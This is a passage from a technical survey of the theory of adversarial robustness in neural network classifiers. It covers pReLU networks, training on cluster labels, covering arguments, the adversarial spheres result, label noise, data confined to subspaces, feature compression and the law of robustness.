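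(1 − a)^p = b₁^p + b₂^p + …

With p = 1, F_p is the earlier bias-free network with one neuron per point, whose shortest successful perturbation uses all K₂ opposing centres and has length 1/√(K₂ + 1). With p = 2, the squares of the b's must sum to (1 − a)², so the squared length is a² + (1 − a)² however many centres the perturbation uses. This is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. With p above 2, using several centres makes the perturbation longer.

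The table gives the distance from a cluster centre to the boundary for classes of equal size.

| Classifier | Distance | K = 20 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, ReLU | 1/√K | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Single centres, ReLU | 1/√(K/2 + 1) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Single centres, pReLU with p ≥ 2 | √2/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The guarantee for F_p on new inputs also requires D/α² to be much larger than K² ln K. For K = 200 and α = 0.1, the dimension D must be far larger than 2,100.

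### The convergence theorem

The 2024 paper conjectured that training a pReLU network from small weights leads to F_p. The 2025 paper proved this for every p > 2 under the following conditions.

- **Network and training:** The network has two layers and no biases. Gradient flow trains both layers on the square loss.
- **Data:** The noise level α is at most some sufficiently small α₀, and D is at least of order 1/α₀². Every cluster contributes the same number of training points, which is at least of order 1/α₀² and less than exponential in 1/α₀².
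- **Size of the starting weights:** Each neuron starts balanced, with |vⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, and the weights are of order α₀^(8K).
- **Starting directions:** Each neuron is clearly closer in angle to one centre of its own class than to the others, or clearly more than 90° from all of them. A neuron's class is the sign of its output weight. Every centre has at least one neuron closest to it.

With high probability, after a time of order ln(1/α₀), the network's output differs from F_p by at most order α₀² on all inputs of length 1. This remains true for a further period of order α₀^(−min(p−2, 2)). During that period, the network withstands perturbations of length up to √2/2 minus a term of order α₀^(2/p) on almost every new input.

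The last term shrinks slowly as the noise falls. For p = 3, the paper's argument guarantees a radius of 0.5 only if the network is within about 0.00014 of F_p. A much looser approximation is enough for an input exactly at a centre. A perturbation of length r turns a vector of length 1 by an angle of at most arcsin r. Rescaling the perturbed input to length 1 does not change the sign of the output, and F_p at the rescaled input is still at least (1 − r²)^(p/2) − r^p. For p = 3 and r = 0.5 this bound is 0.52, so being within 0.52 of F_p is enough, and most of the apparent loss of robustness comes from the proof.

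### Why the neurons separate

The proof has two phases. In the first, the weights are still tiny and the neurons mainly change direction. Let c₁ and c₂ be the cosines of the angles between a neuron and two centres of its own class, with c₁ > c₂ > 0. If one ignores the noise, each centre attracts the neuron with a strength proportional to p·c^(p−1). The ratio of the cosines then changes at the rate

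(ln(c₁/c₂))′ = C·p·(c₁^(p−2) − c₂^(p−2)),

where C is a positive constant. For ReLU, p is 1 and the right-hand side is negative, so the neuron moves towards the average of the two centres. For p = 2 the ratio stays the same. For p above 2 the closer centre's lead grows until the neuron points at that centre alone.

In the second phase the neurons grow. Let S be the sum of ‖wⱼ‖² over the neurons that point at one centre. Apart from small errors, S follows

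S′ = (1 − S)·S,

so it rises to 1 and stops. The network's output at that centre then has absolute value 1, as F_p does. Neurons that started more than 90° from every centre of their class stay small. The noise could still turn the aligned neurons slowly, and the proof can bound this drift only for a limited time, which is why the theorem stops at a finite time.

The square loss makes the second phase easier to analyse, because with the exponential loss the equation becomes S′ = e^(−S)·S, which has no closed-form solution. Min and Vidal note that the first phase works the same way for both losses.

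### The max-margin problem for pReLU

The theorem does not rely on margin maximisation, since the square loss has no exponential tail. But the max-margin problem in parameter space also changes at p = 2. When the training points are the K centres, a balanced neuron with |v|‖w‖ = s adds 2s to ‖θ‖². Its total output over the centres of its class is s Σ cos^p θₖ, where θₖ is its angle to centre k and the sum runs over those centres on which it is active. For p ≥ 2 this sum is at most 1, because the centres are orthonormal and a vector's squared cosines with them add up to at most 1. An output margin of 1 at all K centres therefore requires ‖θ‖² ≥ 2K, and one neuron per centre achieves this.

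For p > 2, a network reaches the minimum only if each of its neurons points at a single centre, and every network that reaches it computes F_p. The global optimum of the max-margin problem then has the largest possible input margin. With K = 20 and classes of equal size, a network of single-centre neurons has ‖θ‖² = 40 for every p. For a network that averages each class, ‖θ‖² is 12.6 when p = 1 and 126 when p = 3.

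On these training points, the second premise, that a large normalised margin implies a large input margin, fails for ReLU but holds at the optimum for pReLU. Whether maximising the normalised margin helps robustness thus depends on which functions the network can represent with a small weight norm. Lyu and Li's theorem still does not prove that training reaches F_p, because it guarantees only convergence to a KKT point, and the network that averages each class is a KKT point for every p.

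### Simulations and real images

The theorem's conditions on the starting weights are much stricter than those met in practice. For K = 20 clusters and α₀ = 0.1, α₀^(8K) is 10^(−160). Random weights also violate the condition on directions, because in D dimensions their cosines with all the centres are only about 1/√D, so no centre is clearly the closest.

Neither condition was necessary in simulations. Min and Vidal trained a pReLU network with p = 3 on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, starting from random weights scaled by 10^(−7). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 approached F_p within 600 steps. Starting closer to the theorem's condition on directions only made the neurons align sooner. The simulations partly answer an objection by Smorodinsky and colleagues, who point out that the theorem covers gradient flow and ignores how many steps gradient descent would need.

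A larger simulation used 12 clusters of class +1 and 8 of class −1 in 2,000 dimensions, with networks 200 neurons wide. The pReLU network with p = 3 was almost as robust as the Bayes classifier, but an ordinary ReLU network was not. A four-layer network, a network with the smooth activation tanh, and a linear classifier also fell short of that robustness.

The pReLU network also lost its robustness when the variance of the starting weights rose from 10^(−4) to 0.25. Removing the division by ‖w‖^(p−1) had the same effect even with small starting weights, although it does not change which functions the network can represent. Robustness therefore depends on the training path as well as the activation function.

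Min and Vidal's 2024 paper tests pReLU on real images. They first trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, so each digit could act as a cluster. Networks with larger p resisted l-infinity attacks on the pixels better, and those with p above 1 were slightly more accurate on unaltered images. They then sorted the 256 classes of the Caltech256 photograph collection into ten arbitrary groups and trained networks on features from a pretrained image classifier. Larger p again improved accuracy and robustness.

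These results show that pReLU can help outside the theorem's setting, but they do not confirm the theorem's explanation. The experiments used initial weights of ordinary size and the Adam optimiser, and the neurons in the MNIST networks did not learn individual digits. pReLU was also more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, where each class is a single digit and the theory predicts no particular benefit. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden representations vary in more directions when p is large, and they leave the reason for further work.

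### Training on cluster labels

The second way to keep the clusters apart is to label them. Li and colleagues still use ordinary ReLU neurons without biases, but train the network to predict which of the k clusters an input came from. Each cluster has its own small group of neurons, whose average output is the cluster's score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the original two-class problem, the classifier adds up the probabilities of the clusters in each class and picks the class with the larger total.

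The assumptions about the data, step size and starting weights are the same as in their theorem on feature averaging. After on the order of k⁸/η steps, where η is the step size, each neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of a single cluster centre, and it stays close for a long period. During that period, the two-class decision is correct on almost all new inputs and withstands perturbations of order √d. That size is the best possible up to a constant factor, because the centres are only √(2d) apart.

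The softmax is essential here, because neurons that point at single centres are not robust if the network simply adds up their outputs. If one rescales the centres to length 1, the trained classifier predicts the sign of

Σ₊ exp(λ max(0, μⱼ·x)) − Σ₋ exp(λ max(0, μⱼ·x)),

where λ is the score that a cluster gets at its own centre. Apart from the ReLU, this is the formula of the Bayes classifier with λ in place of D/α². When λ is well above ln k, the largest inner product dominates and the classifier follows the nearest-centre rule. The theorem guarantees that λ is at least of order ln k.

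Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts the cluster labels almost perfectly but whose two-class decision fails for perturbations of order √(d/k). Each of its neurons points in the direction of the sum of its own cluster centre and all the centres of its class. Cluster labels alone therefore do not guarantee robustness, and the theorem also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent.

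In their experiments on ten synthetic clusters, each neuron trained on ten labels aligned with one cluster centre instead of averaging the centres. The same happened when they retrained the last layers of the pretrained CIFAR-10 network on ten labels. The networks trained on ten labels were also more robust on the synthetic data, as they were on the real images in the previous section.

However, these robustness tests added up the raw scores on each side and compared the totals, instead of using the theorem's rule, which applies the softmax. For ten orthonormal clusters and two-layer networks, adding raw scores gives a distance of only 1/√6, or 0.41, compared with 0.32 for class averages and up to 0.71 with the softmax. The theory thus predicts only a modest gain in the synthetic test, and it gives no figure for the deep networks.

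### What the two routes need

Both approaches produce a classifier in which each neuron responds mainly to one cluster and the strongest response decides the class. pReLU does this by raising responses to a power, and the softmax by exponentiating them. The robust networks of the previous section use biases instead, but gradient flow does not find those biases.

An obvious objection to the first route is that pReLU suits these data unusually well. Its angle penalty is useful when clusters point in clearly different directions, and the theorem assumes that they are exactly orthogonal. For two centres of the same class with inner product ρ, the equation for the neurons' directions shows how much this matters. The direction halfway between the centres repels neurons only if

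p > 2/(1 − ρ).

For orthogonal centres this is the familiar condition p > 2. If ρ = 0.5, p must be above 4, and a neuron with p = 3 that is active on both clusters settles halfway between them. Averaging does less harm here, because both centres are close to their average. A very large p also fails, because the neurons' outputs and gradients almost vanish unless the input is already well aligned, and training stalls.

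The second route requires labels for the clusters, which are rarely available. They exist when someone has merged known categories into two classes, but not when the groups within a category are unknown. Finer labels can also reduce accuracy. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), networks trained on eight subclasses distinguished two broad classes better only when the training set was small. With more data, training directly on the two broad classes gave higher accuracy. The comparison did not cover robustness.

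A network may learn neurons that specialise in single clusters without explicit cluster labels if its task depends on the clusters. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to predict a number from inputs in 25 clusters, where the answer depended on a different direction in each cluster. About 16% of the active neurons in an ordinary ReLU network specialised in a single cluster, with weights within 26° of the plane spanned by the cluster's centre and its predictive direction. Two thirds of these neurons had more than half of their total squared activation on that cluster. Neurons also specialised when the centres were not orthogonal. With only two labels, a network can instead fit orthogonal clusters by averaging them. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not measure robustness, and specialised ReLU neurons alone do not guarantee it.

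A pretrained network's internal representations of real images may be close to a mixture of Gaussians, even though the images themselves are not exactly one. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) fit one Gaussian to each class in such a representation and assign each image to the class whose Gaussian fits it best. They report certified accuracy of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5. The radius depends on a Lipschitz constant that they estimate with CLEVER, the sampling method discussed earlier, so the radius is not proven. The representation also comes from a version of CLIP that had already been adversarially trained. The result supports using cluster structure to build a classifier, but it does not show that ordinary training would find such a classifier.

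The theorem allows for an imperfect fit. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of representations to the fitted mixture is at most ε, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2). Guaranteeing a loss of no more than ten percentage points therefore requires ε ≤ 0.02, which is hard to achieve when the representation has hundreds of dimensions.

Progress on the theorem's other conditions has been partial. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) follows gradient flow from small weights to its limit under the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses. The networks use ordinary ReLU, and the data are orthogonally separable, meaning inner products are positive between points with the same label and negative between points with different labels. This condition excludes classes with several orthogonal clusters, and the main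 theorem describes the learned features but gives no robust radius. Nobody appears to have proved a corresponding guarantee for pReLU networks that have more than two layers or are trained on correlated clusters.

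## From the training points to the whole support

The third premise is that if the decision boundary is far from the training points, it is also far from the whole support. This holds if the training points are dense enough in the support, and the triangle inequality gives the density required.

### The covering argument

Suppose every training point has an input margin of at least γ, and every point of the support lies within ε of a training point of its own class, where ε is less than γ. Take any support point x and a training point xᵢ of the same class at most ε away. If x moves by less than γ − ε, it is still less than γ from xᵢ, so the network assigns it their shared class. The network therefore classifies every support point correctly, and the boundary is at least γ − ε from the support.

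This argument works in any norm and for any classifier, and unlike the compactness argument, it gives a numerical lower bound on the distance. In the earlier example with training points −1 and 1 and an interval for each class, ε is 0.5. The original network has γ = 1, so the guaranteed distance is 0.5, which equals the actual distance. The steep network has γ = 0.05, which is less than ε, so the argument guarantees nothing.

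The difficulty is the number of training points. Suppose that a class fills a cube with sides of length 1 and k dimensions, inside an input space that may have many more. A small cube of side s has its corners s√k/2 from its centre. Dividing the class into small cubes of side 2ε/√k and placing a training point at the centre of each therefore covers it, which takes about

(√k / 2ε)^k

points, the count that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give for a regular grid. No arrangement can use fewer points than the volume of the large cube divided by the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius ε. For ε = 0.25, the numbers are as follows.

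| Intrinsic dimension k | Points in a grid | Minimum for any arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 195 |
| 10 | 280 million | 410,000 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^13 |

The count depends on the intrinsic dimension k, not on the number of pixels. Even so, no arrangement of the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class could cover a cube of eight or more dimensions at this scale. Random samples cover less than the best arrangement because they leave gaps.

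Dense coverage is sufficient but not necessary. Image classifiers label most new images correctly, although few of these can be close to a training image, so they must rely on regularities that are not part of the covering argument. If only 99% of the probability lies within ε of a training point of the right class, the guarantee still holds for 99% of new inputs.

### How far apart image classes are

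The distance between the classes limits γ, since a boundary cannot be more than half that distance from both of the closest points of different classes. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes in four datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The datasets include SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from some of the ImageNet classes).

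| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Largest possible margin on training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The largest possible margin is 1.5 times the usual attack size for SVHN, about 3.5 times for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 18 times for Restricted ImageNet, so overlap between the classes cannot explain why networks fail under these attacks. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

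The true supports may be closer together than the table suggests, because adding points to a sample can reduce the smallest distance between classes but not increase it. Yang and colleagues reply that any closer pairs must be rare, since they do not appear in the test sets, so they should have little effect on test accuracy.

The covering argument needs closeness within each class as well as separation between classes. For it to apply to CIFAR-10, even with the best possible boundary, every new image would have to match some training image of its class to within 0.106 at every pixel, and two photographs of different dogs differ by far more. Yang and colleagues also found that networks trained to be robust were much more accurate on perturbed training images than on perturbed test images, as one would expect if robustness at the training points does not fully extend to new images.

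Some widely separated classes are impossible to learn robustly from a realistic number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes distributions where a fully robust classifier exists and a learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with perfect test accuracy. These distributions label the corners of a hypercube arbitrarily and add a last coordinate whose sign always matches the label.

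For example, let the first 30 coordinates each be −1 or 1, and let the last be 0.01 or −0.01. The sign of the last coordinate predicts the label perfectly, but a perturbation of 0.01 can erase it. The label must then be predicted from the first 30 coordinates, which specify one of about a billion corners of a cube. A million training points give the labels of at most a million corners. A classifier that labeled every corner correctly using only these 30 coordinates could withstand any l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1.

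### Balls around the training points

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked how many training points different classifiers need to be robust within a given radius r. Let R be half the distance between the supports of the classes, so no decision boundary can be more than R from both supports. If a classifier has the largest possible margin, R, at every training point, the covering argument requires ε to be at most R − r.

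A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training point, needs only ε < 2(R − r). An input at distance r from the support of its class has a training point of that class within r + ε, while every training point of another class is at least 2R − r away. The condition on ε makes r + ε smaller than 2R − r, so the closest training point has the correct class.

Doubling ε reduces the number of points by a factor of about 2^k. The exact factor depends on the shape of the support. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension k with R = 1, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate that a classifier known to be right only within balls around its training points needs (2/√(1 + r))^k times as many points as nearest neighbours. For r = 0.5, it needs 135 times as many in 10 dimensions and about 18,000 times as many in 20.

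The two methods differ because the region that a nearest-neighbour classifier assigns to a training point extends a long way at right angles to the sheet. A ball extends equally in all directions, and balls whose radius equals the spacing ε fill almost none of the space around the support. If a grid of such balls covers a flat two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, they fill at most a fraction π/d of the region within ε of the sheet. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, this upper bound is about 0.1%. Most of the region's volume is near its outer edge, where a ball contains only inputs almost directly above its centre.

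This is the borderline case of the covering argument, in which γ = ε and the guaranteed distance is zero. With γ = 2ε, the larger balls around the grid points contain every input within √3·ε of the sheet, except those near its edges. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that training on perturbed inputs near the training points is unlikely to protect the whole support. This warning concerns what such training guarantees, since a network may also classify inputs outside the balls correctly.

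One experiment used 1,000 points sampled from each of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, and placed them in spaces of increasing dimension. Ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the dimension grew, although the circles stayed the same and the samples covered them densely. A nearest-neighbour classifier stayed robust to the same altered inputs. This was an easy test for it because the attacks targeted the networks, but the theorem guarantees the nearest-neighbour classifier a robustness radius of nearly 1 here.

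The best boundary also depends on the norm. Between two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3, the best l2 boundary is a sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both. In 500 dimensions, the best l-infinity boundary comes within an l2 distance of 0.12 of the inner sphere. A margin that holds over the whole support in one norm may therefore be small in another.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

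A network can have a very low error rate and still misclassify a point close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues showed this with the Adversarial Spheres dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other over a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new points after training on 50 million. But an attack that moved inputs only along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point.

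The covering argument doesn't help with these data. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so γ cannot exceed 0.15. Even with 25 million random points on the inner sphere, a typical new point on it is about 1.2 from the nearest one.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small error rate on this sphere has errors close to most points. Among all regions that contain a given share of a sphere, the one with the largest average distance from a random point is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond some flat cut. This fact is an isoperimetric inequality. In n dimensions, one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap containing a share μ of the sphere begins at a height of about

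Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

above the equator. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, so this is also roughly their average distance from the cap. For n = 500 it takes the following values.

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the limit on the average distance to an error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and five sizes of training set. At each stage where they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to this limit, so on these data a network can increase the distance much further only by reducing its error rate.

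The distance of 0.18 is small compared with the spacing of the data, but larger than the best boundary's distance of 0.15 from each sphere. The errors matter more for a guarantee over the whole support, because a boundary that cuts through the inner sphere is at distance zero from the support, even if a test of 20 million points finds no errors.

A simpler network shows how such errors can stay hidden. It uses squared activations instead of ReLU, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies both spheres perfectly if and only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was 10^(−11) or lower. A random input has a small component along every axis, so the errors in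 the coefficients average out. The network misclassifies only inputs that point mostly along the axes whose coefficients are wrong.

Training on 50 million points brought all the coefficients into the correct range, so such errors can be avoided. But when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect classifier, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst losses rose.

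The theorem depends on data being spread evenly in many directions, and real images are not spread this way. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images but is at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be much farther from the images than this network's were.

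*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, the 2023 paper on concentrated classes, gives a more general answer. Suppose all but a fraction δ of each class lies in a small region, and the regions of different classes are at least 2r apart. Then Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier, built from these regions instead of the full supports, is correct and robust at radius r for all but a fraction δ of inputs.

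The spheres meet this condition with r = 0.15 and δ = 0, so Gilmer and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a robust classifier even there. It limits only classifiers that make errors on evenly spread data. If the data form 100 small clusters far apart, a classifier can misclassify one whole cluster, for an error rate of 1%, and make no errors near the other 99. Within a single Gaussian cluster, a similar limit applies at the scale of the noise, so a boundary can stay far from the cluster only if the classifier makes almost no errors there.

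### Mislabelled training points

The covering argument requires the training labels to be correct. If a network fits a mislabelled training point, its prediction there is wrong, and every correctly classified input nearby has an input margin no larger than its distance to that point. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) used this to prove a theorem about any classifier that fits all its training labels, in *How benign is benign overfitting?*.

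They assume that N balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the probability, that each ball contains at least c₂/N, and that all inputs in a ball have the same true class. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If the number of training points is at least

(N / (η·c₂)) · ln(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, perturbations of size 2ρ can make the classifier wrong on at least a share c₁ of new inputs.

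In the proof, each training point has probability at least ηc₂/N of falling in a given ball with the wrong label. The chance that none of the m training points does so is at most e^(−mηc₂/N), which the condition on m makes at most δ/N. By a union bound over the N balls, every ball contains a mislabelled training point with probability at least 1 − δ. Any input in a ball is then within 2ρ of such a point.

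For example, if ten equally probable balls contain all the data, 1% of the labels are wrong, and δ is 1%, then about 6,900 training points are enough. Around 69 of them are mislabelled, and these make every input vulnerable. The classifier can still have an ordinary error rate of almost zero, because it can be right everywhere except in a tiny region around each mislabelled point.

The theorem needs few balls, each with a radius that is small compared with the attack. The number of balls, N, grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, as does the number of training points in the covering argument. For data with many intrinsic dimensions, moderate label noise might leave most inputs far from any mislabelled point.

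Experiments agree with the theorem's prediction. Sanyal and colleagues made noisy copies of one MNIST 0 and one MNIST 1, mislabelled some of them, and trained networks on the result. With enough noise in the images, the networks could fit the wrong labels. Over a range of mislabelling rates, the test error stayed near zero while the error under attack rose sharply. On the full MNIST, adding random labels also raised the error under attack much faster than the test error.

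The theorem is relevant to margin maximisation because Lyu and Li's result applies only once a network fits every training label, including any wrong ones. Adversarial training fits fewer wrong labels than ordinary training does. With random labels on 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, ordinary training fitted every label, while adversarial training failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. Adversarial training still fitted most of the 9,000 random labels.

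Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they do not think label noise is the main cause of fragility, because networks are much more vulnerable than label noise alone would make them.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Even when the support is perfectly covered and correctly labeled, the boundary can be close to it in directions in which the data do not vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider data in a linear subspace P of d-dimensional space, with ℓ dimensions orthogonal to P. They train the hidden weights wⱼ of a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons and no biases, starting from normal random values with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m.

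Each step of gradient descent changes wⱼ by a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in P, so the part of wⱼ perpendicular to P keeps its random initial value. This part doesn't affect the network's output on the data, and therefore doesn't affect the loss, but it makes the network sensitive to perturbations that leave P.

The uncorrected part of each wⱼ has length about √(ℓ/d). If k neurons are active at an input, their contributions point in random directions and add up to a slope of about √(kℓ/(md)), which measures the network's sensitivity there. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the slope is at least 1/√2 times this estimate. If half the neurons are active and ℓ is almost d, this lower bound is about 0.5, however large d is.

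A steep slope at one point does not guarantee a nearby boundary, so they also construct a perturbation that changes the prediction. It is at right angles to P, and its length is at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the prediction. The perturbation adds up the uncorrected parts of all the neurons, with signs that raise the inputs of the opposing neurons and lower those of the others. Apart from its sign and length, it is the same for every input in P.

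If a quarter of the neurons are active and oppose the prediction, the bound is about 45 times the output. For inputs of length √d, the bound shrinks relative to the input length as d grows, but √d is only 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The slope suggests that a much smaller perturbation, one or two times the output, would often be enough. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d). With 3,072 dimensions, that allows at most eight hidden neurons, a limit that Melamed and colleagues attribute to their method of proof.

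These perturbations affect the training points as much as new inputs. The covering argument remains valid, but γ is small, and more training data from P cannot increase it. The problem disappears in the limit of infinite training, because the trained part of the weights grows without bound while the uncorrected part stays the same size. But this growth is so slow that the smallest output margin reaches at most about (ln d)² within a number of steps polynomial in d.

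Both remedies shrink the uncorrected part. One is to start with smaller weights, since reducing their variance from 1/d to about 1/d² keeps the slope at right angles to P no greater than 1/√d. The other is weight decay, which multiplies the uncorrected part by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ the decay strength. For d = 3,072, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay takes about 87,000 steps to reach the same limit.

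Melamed and colleagues prove these improvements for the slope at a given input, not for the distance to the boundary, which they measured experimentally using an attack. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks more robust to perturbations at right angles to the data and to unrestricted ones, but had almost no effect on robustness to perturbations within the 32 dimensions, where training corrects the starting weights.

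Real images lie fairly close to a subspace, but not exactly in one. For CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and for MNIST, 153 of the 784 do. The small variation in the remaining dimensions still changes the weights slightly during training, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

Networks trained on real images seem to leave many directions unconstrained. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the natural images of each class with the set of inputs that a network places in that class. By one measure, the natural images had about ten dimensions. The set of inputs placed in the class had far more for a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

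### Feature compression

A network can also be fragile when the data vary in every direction. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, find that robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible. They attribute this to networks using only a small part of the information that separates the classes. The idea builds on *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which points out that an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores.

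The simplest example from Gao and colleagues has d random points in d dimensions, each in its own class, with standard normal coordinates. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands perturbations of up to about √(d/2). Gao and colleagues compare this classifier with a linear network whose score for each class is exactly 1 at that class's point and 0 at all the others.

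The weight vector for a class must then be orthogonal to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one direction. The point's component in that direction is a standard normal number, typically about 0.7 in size, although the whole point has length √d. Removing this component reduces the class's score to 0, and a further change of similar size can raise a rival's score to 1. For d = 3,072, a perturbation of a few units therefore changes the prediction, while the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands about 39.

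The requirement of exact scores causes this fragility, not linearity. Using each point as the weight vector for its own class gives a linear network that is about as robust as nearest neighbours. Its scores for the wrong classes are small compared with its score for the right class, but not exactly 0. Training with the cross-entropy loss does not require exact scores, so the theorem does not determine whether training finds the fragile network or the robust one.

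A second example comes closer to answering this. Each input is x = Az, where A is a random matrix and z is a list of d signs. The label is the last sign in z. There are 2^d inputs, far more than the near-orthogonality condition of Vardi and colleagues allows. A linear network that outputs exactly 1 or −1 at every input is again fragile to perturbations of constant size, even though points of opposite classes are at least a constant times √d apart.

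Gao and colleagues trained linear networks on such data with d = 12, using the cross-entropy loss and Adam. In 18 of the 20 runs that fitted all the data, the weights pointed in nearly the predicted direction. On average, these networks withstood 36% of the perturbation that the best classifier would; the prediction was 33%. Training found nearly the fragile solution even though nothing required exact scores, but the experiment used only a small number of dimensions.

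For non-linear networks, their theorem is local. Close to a given input, a perturbation can have the same effect on two classes' scores as a move from one class towards the other, even if it reproduces only the part of that move that lies along the scores' gradients. If the gradients pointed in random directions, this part would be smaller than the full move by a factor of order √d. The theorem does not prove that training produces such gradients. In an experiment with ReLU networks and d = 17, attacks succeeded at about 15% of the distance that the best classifier would withstand. This is close to the value predicted from the measured angle between the gradient and the direction separating the classes.

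## How network size limits smoothness and distance

A group of theorems called the law of robustness supports the fourth premise, that more parameters help. Under this law, a network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy labels without being steep somewhere. The law sets a minimum size for a smooth network, but it does not imply that training a network of that size makes it smooth.

### The law for two-layer networks

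Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*, considered n random training points of length about 1 in d dimensions, with random signs as labels. They conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant L of at least

c·√(n/m)

for some constant c > 0. The conjecture allows any Lipschitz activation function and weights of any size.

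Each neuron has about d weights, so about n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels. According to the conjecture, L is at least of order √d for a network this small, and it can stay constant only if the network has roughly one neuron per training point. Random points in many dimensions are about √2 apart, so some function with a constant L fits their labels.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture when n is close to d, and for polynomial activations of degree q when n is close to d^q. They also proved a weaker version that replaces L with an upper bound based on the spectral norm of the weight matrix.

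### The law for any number of layers

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any family of functions with p adjustable parameters. Apart from constants and logarithms, a function in the family that fits the labels too well must have

L ≥ √(nd/p).

A two-layer network has p ≈ md, which gives √(n/m) again. The theorem makes three assumptions.

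- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant on most inputs. Precisely, f(x) differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)). Uniform data on a sphere of radius 1 have this property, as do Gaussian data of length about 1. The theorem also covers mixtures of a few such distributions, although a mixture need not have the property itself, because a smooth function can take different values on separate clusters.
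- The labels are noisy. If σ² is the average variance of a label given its input, "too well" means a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε on the training set. Without noise, a simple smooth function might fit the labels with few parameters.
- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function.

The proof first considers one function f, chosen independently of the data. To fit random signs, f must equal 1 at about half of the training points and −1 at the others. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of these values, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), leaving out constants. The probability that f fits all n points is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). For a family of N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times this bound, so a fit is very unlikely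 unless L is at least about √(nd/ln N).

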